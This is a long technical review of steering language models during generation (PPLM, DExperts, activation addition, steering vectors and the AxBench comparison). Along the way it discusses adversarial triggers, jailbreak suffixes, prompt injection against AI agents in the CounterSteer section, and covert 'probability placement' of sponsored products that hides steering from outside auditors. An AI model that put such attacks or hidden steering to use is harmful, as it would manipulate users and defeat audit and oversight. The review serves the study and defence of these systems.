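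The DExperts figures fit a simple account in which steering adds a constant to the log-odds. Going from 50% to 94.5% raises the log-odds by 2.84, and the same increase takes a starting probability of about 3% to 36%. The true starting rate could well have been 3% rather than zero, because a prompt with a 3% chance of a positive continuation would still produce 25 negative ones in a row almost half the time. The calculation treats all prompts in a group as identical, which they weren't, but it shows how the same increase in log-odds can look strong in one context and weak in another.

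Stronger steering would move the negative prompts further but make the text less fluent. Liu and colleagues varied the steering strength, α, from −3.4 to 3.4 and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and perplexity. They chose 3.2 because beyond that point each further gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency.

### Steering that leaves no text behind

A hidden instruction in a prompt can leak when a user gets the model to repeat it. A change to the logits adds no words to the context, so the model has nothing to repeat. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, August 2026) examines what this means for people who audit commercial systems from the outside.

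Let P be a model's next-token distribution in some context, and let Q be any other distribution that gives zero probability to tokens that have zero probability under P. Adding log( Q(w) / P(w) ) to the logit of each token w turns P into Q exactly. An auditor who sees only outputs drawn from Q therefore can't tell whether the developer trained a model to have, for example, a political slant or steered a different model to produce it.

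Camargo describes a commercial version called "probability placement", in which an operator makes an assistant more likely to recommend a sponsor's product without labelling it as advertising. Rival products would still appear sometimes, so no single answer would prove that the operator had intervened. The paper reports no experiments and no evidence that any provider does this. It notes that some providers already alter token probabilities at scale to watermark text, and it cites work from 2026 that changes the meaning and style of text through the logits.

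The proof covers one context at a time. Imitating a different model in every context would require the added scores to change with each one, and computing them could take a second model as complex as the one being imitated. An auditor could more easily detect a crude policy, such as always favouring one brand name, by swapping brands in otherwise identical questions, but would then know only that the system is biased, not which part is responsible. As a remedy, Camargo proposes that providers publish cryptographic commitments to both the model's weights and any rules applied during generation, so that authorised auditors can check that the declared system is the one running.

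## Steering with gradients from a classifier

Guidance, GeDi and DExperts all change the scores (logits) of candidate words after GPT-2 has processed the prompt. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, acts one stage earlier. It changes the key-value history, so GPT-2 computes the logits from an altered representation of the text so far. The weights of the 345M GPT-2 model don't change. Dathathri and colleagues also tested PPLM against adversarial triggers, and the number of toxic outputs fell by more than 90%.

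### Altering the stored past

PPLM aims for texts x that have an attribute a, such as a topic or a positive tone. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

GPT-2 gives p(x), the probability of the text, and a small attribute model gives p(a | x), a score for how well the text fits the attribute. Suppose that after "The potato", GPT-2 assigns a recipe four times the probability of a research report, while an attribute model for science scores the recipe 0.05 and the report 0.9. Multiplying each text's probability by its score makes the report 4.5 times as probable as the recipe.

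No program can score every possible text in this way, so PPLM approximates the target one token at a time:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and the attribute model scores the result.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise with each number in the key-value history.
3. The program moves the history a small step in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the first three steps, for 3 to 10 rounds in all.
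4. GPT-2 computes a new distribution from the altered history, and the sampling routine draws the next token.

If H is the original history and ΔH the change to it, which starts at zero, each round applies

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), ‖g‖ is its length in a given layer, and the step size α sets the steering strength. With γ = 1, the value used for classifiers, each round moves the history by exactly α in every layer, whatever the gradient's length.

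The simplest attribute model is a list of words. The science list includes "atom", "gravity" and "telescope", and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. Dathathri and colleagues wanted a listed word to appear at least once, not at every position, so they divided each gradient by the largest one so far, which keeps the steps small where a topic word would fit badly. They also changed only the history of the latest five tokens, because this made the text more fluent.

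For sentiment and toxicity, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, trained on the average of GPT-2's output vectors. The classifier needs text to score, but the next token hasn't been chosen yet, and sampling one would leave no gradient to follow. PPLM therefore runs GPT-2 one step ahead on an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities, and the classifier scores the resulting output.

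Dathathri and colleagues describe the updates as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The words of the prompt stay the same, but changing a key alters how much attention later positions give a word, and changing a value alters what they receive from it. In the 345M model, each token's stored keys and values contain 49,152 numbers. PPLM can adjust each number by any amount, while someone editing the prompt can only exchange one token for another. "Reinterpretation" is a metaphor, since the altered keys and values may not match those produced by any text a user could type.

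### Two brakes on the updates

Without a constraint, PPLM's updates soon produce text that the attribute model scores highly but that no person would write. PPLM and trigger search both use gradients, and PPLM can exploit flaws in a small classifier as trigger search exploits flaws in GPT-2.

The first restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. PPLM multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before computing the gradient, so a change that distorts the distribution improves the total only if it raises the attribute score by more than the penalty.

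The second restraint blends the steered distribution p̃ with the unsteered one:

final p(w) ∝ p̃(w)^0.9 × p(w)^0.1

This blend is the guidance formula with a strength of 0.9, applied to the difference between steered and unsteered GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues used exponents from 0.8 to 0.95 for p̃. Suppose steering raises two words to 10%, one from 1% and the other from 0.0001%. Before rescaling, the blend gives them 7.9% and 3.2%, so the word that was less likely without steering ends up with the lower probability.

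The attribute model can also rank finished texts. In the topic and sentiment tests, Dathathri and colleagues generated texts in batches of ten, discarded repetitive ones and kept those that scored highest. Reranking also works on ordinary GPT-2 output, so they could measure what steering adds to reranking.

### Topics

In the main test, each method generated 420 texts across seven topics, starting from 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on". Human raters judged whether each text was on topic and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

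| Method | On topic | Fluency | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 |
| Reranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 |
| Steering | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 32.1 |

The paper's running text swaps the first two percentages, but its results for individual topics agree with the order shown here.

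Weighted decoding multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11 without changing GPT-2's internals. Unlike PPLM, it doesn't raise the probability of related words outside the list. In one PPLM sample on science, GPT-2 produced "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws". Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting the output. This was a fair reading of their results, but they compared PPLM with only one crude form of reweighting, which did better on legal topics (63.3% on topic, against 40.6% for PPLM with reranking). GeDi and DExperts, which reweight the output in more refined ways, later reduced toxicity more than PPLM. In 2021 Liu and colleagues scored the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, and the average was 0.52 for PPLM, 0.36 for GeDi and 0.31 for DExperts.

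Raters judged the texts in pairs, so a method's exact score depends on which method it was paired with. Steering with reranking scored 51.7% when paired with other variants of PPLM but 47.8% when paired with weighted decoding. Results also varied widely by topic. Steering with reranking raised the share of on-topic texts from 20.0% to 69.4% for politics, but only from 4.4% to 27.2% for military topics. Overall, almost half of the texts were still off topic, even though the openings were chosen to fit nearly any topic.

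Prompts that fit poorly with the target topic needed a larger step size. To make GPT-2 continue "The potato" with religion, or "The pizza" with military matters, Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple the usual 0.01. The text still stayed on the prompt's subject. When they steered "My dog died" towards a positive tone, the continuation was still about a death, but the narrator expressed love and gratitude for the one who had died.

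Only a limited range of step sizes is useful. In one series of samples that began with "The potato" and were steered towards science, a step size of 0.005 still produced an ordinary passage about a food crop. At 0.02 the text described a published study of potato genes, and at 0.05 it broke down into repeating the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after 20 tokens greatly reduced such repetition in the paper's examples.

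### Sentiment

The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, but the openings were unrelated to films. Dathathri and colleagues used each method to generate 45 texts for each sentiment.

| Method | Correct sentiment | When aiming for positive | When aiming for negative | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 alone | 19.3% | 3.7% | 34.8% | 3.54 |
| Reranking | 41.5% | 28.1% | 54.8% | 3.65 |
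| Steering | 39.6% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 73.7% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 3.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 3.67 |

Steering alone did no better than reranking, which picks the best of several ordinary samples. Steering also made the text noticeably worse. Nearly all of its gain came from positive texts, which GPT-2 rarely produced unprompted. For negative texts the gain was three percentage points. The two methods together did much better than either alone. This makes sense, because reranking can only choose from the samples it is given, and steering shifts the whole range of those samples towards the target sentiment.

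Steering lowered the human fluency rating by three quarters of a point, but this drop could not be detected from perplexity alone. Perplexity was 42.1 for plain GPT-2 and 41.8 with steering.

PPLM is also slow because every new token needs several forward and backward passes, so Liu and colleagues tested it on only a tenth of their prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) instead describes adjusting the input embeddings and observing how the output changes, which requires no access to the logits.

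### The contest with adversarial triggers

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on a public collection of toxic comments and reversed the direction of the updates. They used ten rounds per token with a step size of 0.02 and no reranking, so any improvement came from the steering. They prompted the model with ten triggers, made with code released by Wallace and colleagues, and with the names of three ethnic or religious groups. For each prompt, they generated 50 continuations with steering and 50 without.

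With steering, toxic continuations of the triggers fell from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%). The rates for individual triggers ranged from 48% to 82% before steering and from 2% to 12% after it. Toxic continuations of the three group names fell only from 15 of 150 to 10 of 150, and for one name they rose from 4 to 5.

Four volunteers labelled the texts as toxic or not toxic. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed or whether they could tell which texts came from the steered model. It also refers to nine triggers in the appendix but lists ten. These problems could not plausibly explain the large drop in toxicity after the triggers, where every p-value is below 0.000002. Even if each trigger counts as a single observation, toxicity would fall after all ten by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

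For the group names, the p-values are 0.23, 0.07 and 0.36, so none of the changes is statistically significant. The last value also appears to be wrong. The paper tests whether toxicity fell, but toxicity rose for that name, so the p-value should be about 0.64.

Later studies found that PPLM had little effect with other natural prompts. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) ran PPLM on 5,000 of the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with Perspective API. Liu and colleagues used non-toxic prompts from the same collection.

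| Prompts | Measure | Without PPLM | With PPLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten triggers | Toxic continuations | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| Three group names | Toxic continuations | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 5,000 highly toxic prompts | Average toxicity score out of 100 | 49.2 | 46.0 |
| 1,000 non-toxic prompts | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last two rows use GPT-2 large as the baseline, and better settings might have improved PPLM's results there. Xu and colleagues also found that PPLM made the text very repetitive on the highly toxic prompts, where the score for variety of wording dropped from 61.7 to 18.8.

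If steering simply overrode the prompt, it should have had more effect than this on ordinary hostile text. The results also don't fit a fixed change in log-odds whatever the prompt, although DExperts' effect on sentiment was consistent with one. Going from 63.6% to 4.6% lowers the log-odds of a toxic continuation by 3.59. The same reduction would take the toxicity rate for the group names from 10% to 0.3%, or less than one toxic text in 150, but the volunteers found ten.

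Part of that gap could come from how toxicity was measured. The classifier may detect crude abuse more easily than subtle prejudice, and volunteers may label a few borderline texts toxic whichever method produced them. But steered text was no more toxic after a trigger than after a plain group name. This pattern would also appear if steering had stopped the triggers from working, so that GPT-2 treated them as strings of fragments and produced toxic text at its usual low rate.

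### Would any disturbance have broken the triggers?

The search for a trigger chooses each token based on the activations of an unmodified model. Any change to those activations might make the trigger less effective, in which case little of the effect would be due to the classifier's gradient in particular.

There is good evidence that optimised strings tend to stop working when their text is altered. Subhash and colleagues found that most reorderings of the original GPT-2 trigger failed. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports similar results for strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Altering only 10% of the string, by inserting random characters or overwriting a run of characters, reduced the success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM uses this as a defence by running several randomly altered copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote.

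*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) formalizes this fragility by calling an adversarial string k-unstable if every string that differs from it in at least k characters fails. Taken literally, this condition is too strict for GPT-2 triggers. Searches have found many that work, and if two of the same length differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable. A trigger can still be fragile under random changes when other triggers work.

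Random changes can interfere with an attack in two ways, as *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) shows for text classifiers. Changes made after the attack, such as swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back, stop some of the strings the attacker has already found from working. Changes made during the attack also corrupt the feedback that guides the search. The PPLM test used only finished triggers, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could have found new ones with the steering switched on.

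PPLM doesn't alter the text, though, and GPT-2 may tolerate noise in its activations better than noise in its prompt. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested random vectors in the largest GPT-2. Vectors as large as a steering vector for anger didn't noticeably change the kind of text the model wrote. Vectors ten times that size shifted the output but left it about as coherent as before. These tests used ordinary prompts, but a trigger may depend on a more delicate combination of activations.

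The original trigger worked almost as well on the 345M GPT-2 as on the 117M model it came from, although every weight was different. This is another reason to doubt that very small disturbances stop triggers from working. But models trained on the same data learn similar features, so a trigger could transfer between them and still fail when something shifts the model's activations.

A control experiment could settle much of this by replacing PPLM's change to the history with a random one of the same length in each layer, then counting toxic continuations after the same ten triggers. If the rate stayed near 64%, the direction of the gradient would clearly matter, whereas if it fell to 5%, almost any disturbance would have worked. The experiment should also match the KL divergence from unsteered GPT-2, because two changes of equal length can shift the output by very different amounts. In the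 tests on the largest GPT-2, the random vector changed the next-token distribution more than the anger vector did.

Dathathri and colleagues didn't run this control, and nobody seems to have run it since. Some researchers use noise itself as a defence. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings. Some versions preserve each embedding's direction, because the direction may carry its meaning. Adding noise to embeddings is closer to PPLM than changing characters is, but this work doesn't involve GPT-2's triggers.

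### A second method with the same score

Xu and colleagues also brought toxic output after the ten triggers down to 23 of 500, using a method they call self-detoxification. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts, collected about 130,000 of its continuations and trained a small GPT-2 on them until it wrote toxic text by habit. During generation, GPT-2 large proposes its k most probable next tokens, and the toxic model scores them. The program then favours the candidates that the toxic model considers least likely:

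p(w) ∝ exp(−v(w) + αu(w)), for the k candidates only

Here v is the toxic model's logit, u is GPT-2 large's logit and α sets how much the original ranking counts. Xu and colleagues set α to zero, so GPT-2 large only determines which tokens are eligible. Like DExperts with only an anti-expert, the method acts on the output and does not change the stored history.

The identical totals are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues copied the figures for GPT-2 and PPLM from the 2019 paper, where volunteers had labelled the texts. They did no human evaluation, to avoid exposing people to highly toxic text, so a classifier apparently scored their 500 samples. They also used a larger base model.

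After highly toxic natural prompts, self-detoxification reduced the average score from 49.2 to 26.1, while PPLM reduced it only to 46.0. Self-detoxification was also about five times as fast. So a method can work against both triggers and hostile prose, but the trigger test alone couldn't distinguish such a method from one with little effect on prose. Self-detoxification's success also doesn't rule out the possibility that the triggers are fragile. Once it selects a harmless first word, the text departs from the racist sentences that the trigger search targeted, and that word becomes part of the context for everything after it.

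### Attackers who know about the steering

A harder test would let the attacker search again with access to the steered model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, became much more resistant to adversarial suffixes when certain internal features linked to refusal were kept active. But those suffixes had been optimised on Phi-3 with the steering off, or on other models. Like the PPLM test, this result doesn't show whether steering would withstand an attack optimised against the steered model.

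*AlphaSteer* (2025) tests steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an attacker with full access to the steering. The attacker ran GCG, the search method from 2023, for 200 steps. The unsteered model resisted 57.5% of attacks. Adding a fixed vector that promotes refusal raised this to 79.5%, and AlphaSteer, which adapts its change to the prompt, reached 95.5%. Steering evidently helps somewhat against a search designed to defeat it, although 200 steps is fairly few and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

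In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) used current open models to run both checks missing from the PPLM experiment. CounterSteer protects AI agents against instructions planted in web pages or emails. It subtracts a fixed vector from the residual stream at every token of the retrieved text, whether or not the text contains an attack. In the control experiment, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted vector and 19.1% with random vectors of matched size. The fitted vector's direction therefore probably mattered, not just the disturbance from subtracting a vector. However, with only a handful of random vectors, the exact p-value was 0.125.

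Russinovich then gave a gradient-based attacker the exact steering vector and its strength. The resulting suffixes succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Without the steering, the same suffixes succeeded in 22 cases, fewer than the 26 in which the planted instruction worked with no suffix. The suffixes therefore didn't help even against the undefended model, so the low success rate under steering may partly reflect a weak attack.

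Plain language was more effective. Another attacker tried up to 24 ordinary wordings per case on the steered model. At least one wording worked in 3 of the 18 cases where the aim was to make the agent use a tool of the attacker's choice, and in 13 of the 18 where the aim was only to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as a value passed to a tool. The best wordings were bland corrections with no show of authority, unlike most of the examples used to compute the vector. PPLM had a similar weakness. It suppressed nonsense triggers in the 2019 test, but Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that it only slightly reduced toxicity after hostile natural prompts.

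Nobody seems to have searched for triggers against PPLM. PPLM computes a new change for every token, so an attacker has no fixed vector to cancel, and a gradient search would have to work backwards through up to ten rounds of updates for each token. A fixed steering vector looks easier to cancel. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for suffixes whose activations match those that a steering vector would produce. If tokens can imitate a steering vector, some may also be able to imitate its opposite and so cancel it.

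## Steering by adding a vector to the activations

PPLM needs a trained attribute model and several backward passes for every token it generates. In 2023, Turner and colleagues found that they could also steer GPT-2 with activation addition, which takes much less computation. The method runs the model on two short contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it processes a third text. It needs no training or gradients. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes the method, and the paper's latest version, from October 2024, adds tests on newer models.

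Most of the early experiments used GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models. The best-known one used the prompt "I hate you because" and the contrasting pair "Love" and "Hate". The model continued the prompt with an insult when it was not steered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when it was. The researchers picked this example from 30 samples and most of their other examples from three samples each, so the examples show what the method can do but not how often it works.

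### Two prompts and one vector

For the prompt "I hate you because", the method works like this:

1. The program runs GPT-2 on "Love" and on "Hate" and records the residual stream at each position just before layer 6. If one prompt has fewer tokens, spaces fill the gap.
2. It subtracts the "Hate" record from the "Love" record. The difference is the steering vector, with 1,600 numbers for each position.
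3. It multiplies the vector by the steering strength c, in this case 5.
4. It runs GPT-2 on the user's prompt as far as layer 6, adds the scaled vector at the first few positions, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation.

At position i, the new residual stream is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c × (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

where h comes from the user's prompt, h⁺ from "Love" and h⁻ from "Hate". Every prompt starts with the same end-of-text marker, whose activations don't depend on what follows, so the difference there is zero. "Hate" takes up two tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the vector changes the streams at "I" and "hate" and leaves "you" and "because" alone.

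GPT-2 predicts the next token from the stream at "because", so the change can reach that stream only through attention. From layer 6 onwards, the heads compute keys and values from the altered streams. Suppose a head at "because" gives equal attention to all four words, and the values it collects, on an invented scale of affection, are −4 for "hate" and 0 for the rest. Its output is then −1. Now suppose the vector raises the attention score of "I" by 1 and its value to 6, and ignore any change at "hate". "I" then gets 48% of the attention, and the output rises to 2.2.

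The altered keys and values also stay in the key-value history, where every later token can attend to them, so the program adds the vector only once. PPLM instead computes a new change to the history at each step.

Adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting anything worked poorly, and subtracting even the activations for a space helped. The activations for "Love" probably include a lot that any short prompt would produce, and subtracting the activations for a second prompt removes much of it.

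At a strength of 1, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues used it at a strength of 10. They estimate that after GPT-2 rescales the stream, the vector makes up around 90% of it at the altered positions.

### Prompts as a special case

An ordinary prompt can also be described as an activation addition. If every residual stream starts at zero, adding the prompt's embeddings before the first layer (layer 0) with a strength of +1 produces exactly the streams of a normal run.

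The researchers warn against treating most activation additions as prompts, because these additions can do things a prompt can't. Each position in a prompt holds one token, but a vector can add three times the activation for "wedding" and subtract three times the activation for a space at a position that already holds "I". Researchers can also add a vector at layer 20, after earlier layers have combined the words into a more abstract representation.

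Turner and colleagues suggest that this freedom could bring out abilities that no prompt can reach. Suppose a model was trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It would correctly assign eloquent mathematics a low probability, so perhaps no prompt would produce any, but a vector might activate both skills at once. They didn't test this example, but they did add a love vector and a wedding vector together, and reported that combining vectors sometimes works.

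### "Weddings" as a vector and as a word

If a steering vector only acted like an extra word, prepending that word should have the same effect. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write about trends in the wedding and shipping industries and split the text into sentences. They measured GPT-2 XL's perplexity on each sentence, once with the word "weddings" in front and once with a steering vector added at layer 16 with strength 1. The vector was the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space. They divided each perplexity by the unmodified model's perplexity on the same text, so a ratio below 1 means that the change improved GPT-2 XL's predictions.

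| Text | Perplexity ratio with the vector | Perplexity ratio with the word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Not about weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding text, the vector and the word did almost equally well. On other text, the vector made almost no difference, while the word clearly made the model's predictions worse. A perplexity ratio of 1.132 makes a 20-token sentence about 12 times less probable.

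The word alone was a weak baseline, though. The researchers point out that someone who wanted text about weddings would sensibly ask for it in a sentence, not just put "weddings" at the start. A stray plural noun is also an odd way to begin a sentence about shipping, and because sentences are scored separately, GPT-2 has little text over which to recover from it. The test is good evidence that the vector and the word act differently, but it doesn't show that vectors work better than well-written prompts.

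The result also depended on the layer at which the researchers added the vector. Perplexity on the shipping sentences rose noticeably when they added it before layer 9 or earlier, but not when they added it between layers 10 and 17. At layer 16, strengths above 3 started to do harm, and the researchers concede that the higher strengths used in some of their more striking demonstrations probably made the model worse at other things.

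The effect also looks narrow at the level of single tokens. The vector made "wedding" the most probable next token after "I'm excited because I'm going to a". That token contributed 0.781 to the KL divergence from the unsteered distribution, more than 30 times as much as the next-largest contributor, the first piece of "bridal".

### Embeddings and random vectors

GPT-2 might still be responding mainly to the original word, since a token's embedding remains part of its residual stream. Turner and colleagues tested this with the anger vector, which normally comes from the activations just before layer 20. At layer 20, they instead added ten times the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm". The completions were at most slightly angrier than usual.

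This comparison is not quite fair, because embeddings are much shorter than the streams at layer 20 and may have been too weak. A vector taken just before layer 2 gives better evidence. It made some completions angry, and it became more effective when scaled up by a factor of about 2.9 to match the normal vector's length. It still didn't work as well as the normal vector, so layers 2 to 19 seem to contribute something important to the effect. The researchers judged these effects by reading samples and did not count the results.

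Length alone doesn't explain the steering either, since random vectors as long as the anger vector had no such effect. The choice of words also matters. The lower-case pair "anger" and "calm" gave a vector of similar length that did very little, and nobody has explained why.

### Where GPT-2 XL resisted

The researchers spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2 XL write in French and didn't find one. When they added the difference between the activations for "Je m'appelle" and "My name is", the model wrote in English that "appelle" was a mare. GPT-2 may have seen too little French in training for this kind of steering to work.

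They also failed to give the model a conditional instruction by steering. They built a vector from a sentence telling the model to follow the word "goose" with a scream. On a prompt about birds in New York, the steered model produced broken text with some screaming. The vector had conveyed part of the sentence's content but not the rule. However, they don't report giving GPT-2 XL the same rule as a written prompt, and a base model might have ignored that too.

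Adding a wedding vector later in the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" produced more wedding words, but adding it at the end made the text incoherent. With the vector at the front, 100 completions averaged 0.70 wedding words each. The average was 0.81 with the vector in the middle and 0.87 with it at the end. With the vector at the end, the most probable words after "said" were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer", which fit after "wedding" but not after "said". The vector had largely replaced the information at the position that predicts the next token, and there was no later position to combine it with the rest of the prompt.

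High strengths had inconsistent effects. A vector for talking constantly about weddings produced broken sentences at a strength of 100, while the anger vector left the text coherent at 2,000. A strength of 2,000 has a limited effect because GPT-2 rescales the stream before each block, so the vector just makes up nearly all of the stream at the altered positions. This doesn't explain why the wedding vector broke the text at 100, and the researchers say they don't know.

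One possible reason is that the vectors covered different shares of their prompts. The wedding vector came from sentences of five and seven words, so it covered most of an eight-word prompt. The anger vector covered only the first two tokens of a 13-word prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise. The steered continuation wasn't noticeably angry, so the altered positions may have had little effect on the later tokens. Trying both vectors on prompts of several lengths would test this.

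Steering was also easier with some prompts. In another experiment, the researchers added only part of the wedding vector, setting the rest of its 1,600 numbers to zero, and counted wedding words in GPT-2's continuations of six prompts. They had chosen "I went up to my friend and said" because its continuation could mention a wedding, and it needed a smaller part of the vector than the other five. Those five, including one about diet trends, produced wedding words only when at least 60% of the numbers were included. PPLM also needed larger steps when the target topic fitted the prompt badly.

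### Results and claims in the 2024 version

The later version of the paper replaces some of the hand-picked samples with counts. With the wedding vector added at layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without it. This test seems to have used the same inviting prompt. The gains were much smaller for other topics. Turner and colleagues generated 100 completions of "Did you know that" for each of several topics and asked GPT-3.5 whether each was relevant to the topic. A vector with a strength of 2 raised the share judged relevant by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for art, where it didn't help.

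To look for side effects, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL 29,774 factual sentences to complete, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. Adding the wedding vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top choices. But GPT-2 XL ranks the right answer first only about 10% of the time on this test, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and results from one mild vector may not apply to stronger ones.

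They also used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make text less toxic and to change the sentiment of film reviews partway through. They ran these tests on OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion).

| Test | Model | Without vector | With vector | Perplexity of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average toxicity score | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Average toxicity score | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
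| Negative review turns positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Negative review turns positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive review turns negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 → 24.2 |
| Positive review turns negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |

Adding the vector moved every result in the intended direction, but the larger sentiment changes came with a clear loss of fluency. Toxicity fell modestly.

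The paper also claims the best published result for turning negative text positive, but this depends on comparing LLaMA-3 with methods run on older models. On OPT, a 2023 decoding method called PREADD did better, with 62.4% against 56.4%. PREADD's output had a perplexity of 67.1, which looks much less fluent, but it was sampled from the full distribution. Turner and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.3, which lowers perplexity by itself. The prompting results in the paper have the same problem, so the fairest comparison is between each model with and without the vector.

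Some claims are more cautious in the later version of the paper. In 2023, the researchers described activation additions as nearly as easy to use as prompts. The later version lists the need to choose a layer and a strength as a drawback, and says that prompting takes fewer resources and is more flexible. It also reports that three vectors failed on Llama-1-13B: one for anger, one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and one meant to keep it from talking about people getting hurt.

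### Vectors that push the wrong way

A vector from one pair of words can pick up accidents of those words. Contrastive activation addition, a later variant, averages over many examples instead:

s = average over examples of [ a(question, wanted answer) − a(question, unwanted answer) ]

Here a is the residual stream at the answer token. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the wanted answer and "No" as the unwanted one.

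Averaging over examples doesn't make steering vectors reliable. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that whether steering works depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made the vector fail. For some, much of the apparent success came from biases in the examples that were unrelated to the concept.

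Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering has the opposite of the intended effect. They used Llama2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and views. For each set, they built a vector from 250 examples and tested on 500 others whether it raised the logit of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one. The vector lowered this relative logit for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. These figures include tiny decreases, so they don't mean that the model switched to the unwanted answer a third of the time.

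Braun and colleagues trace the failures to the directions of the differences that the examples give. The average describes the differences well if they point roughly the same way, but describes few of them if they point in many directions. In two dimensions, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average. Across the 36 sets, high similarity went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

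A second measure gave roughly the same ranking. The researchers projected the activations onto the line between the average activation for wanted answers and the average for unwanted ones. The two groups formed separate clusters for behaviours that were easy to steer and overlapped for those that were difficult.

Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors with similarities as low as 0.07, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to make steering work for a behaviour that has no consistent direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examines the limits of such linear approximations. The 2025 study covers only one model and two-choice questions, and steering can fail in other ways when the model writes free text.

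### Competing with a written instruction

Users of current chat models can simply ask for what they want, so the natural baseline for a steering vector is a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this comparison. It uses the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. The benchmark tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer.

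A language model judged every answer on three points, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the request and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. A vector that makes every answer praise the bridge therefore scores zero if the answers don't address the request. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the requests and scored it on the other half, so no method could benefit from a strength chosen to fit the test requests.

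Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, a new method that learns its vector from examples by gradient descent, came close. Plain difference vectors were worse for steering but among the best for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be less good for producing it.

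Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features with only a few active at a time, also did badly. Researchers had hoped to use single features as ready-made steering vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. When they used supervised data to help select and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark, though this doesn't change prompting's first place.

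The ranking may not hold for GPT-2, which is a base model. AxBench uses Gemma, which was trained to follow instructions, so prompting has an advantage there that it lacks in the wedding test.

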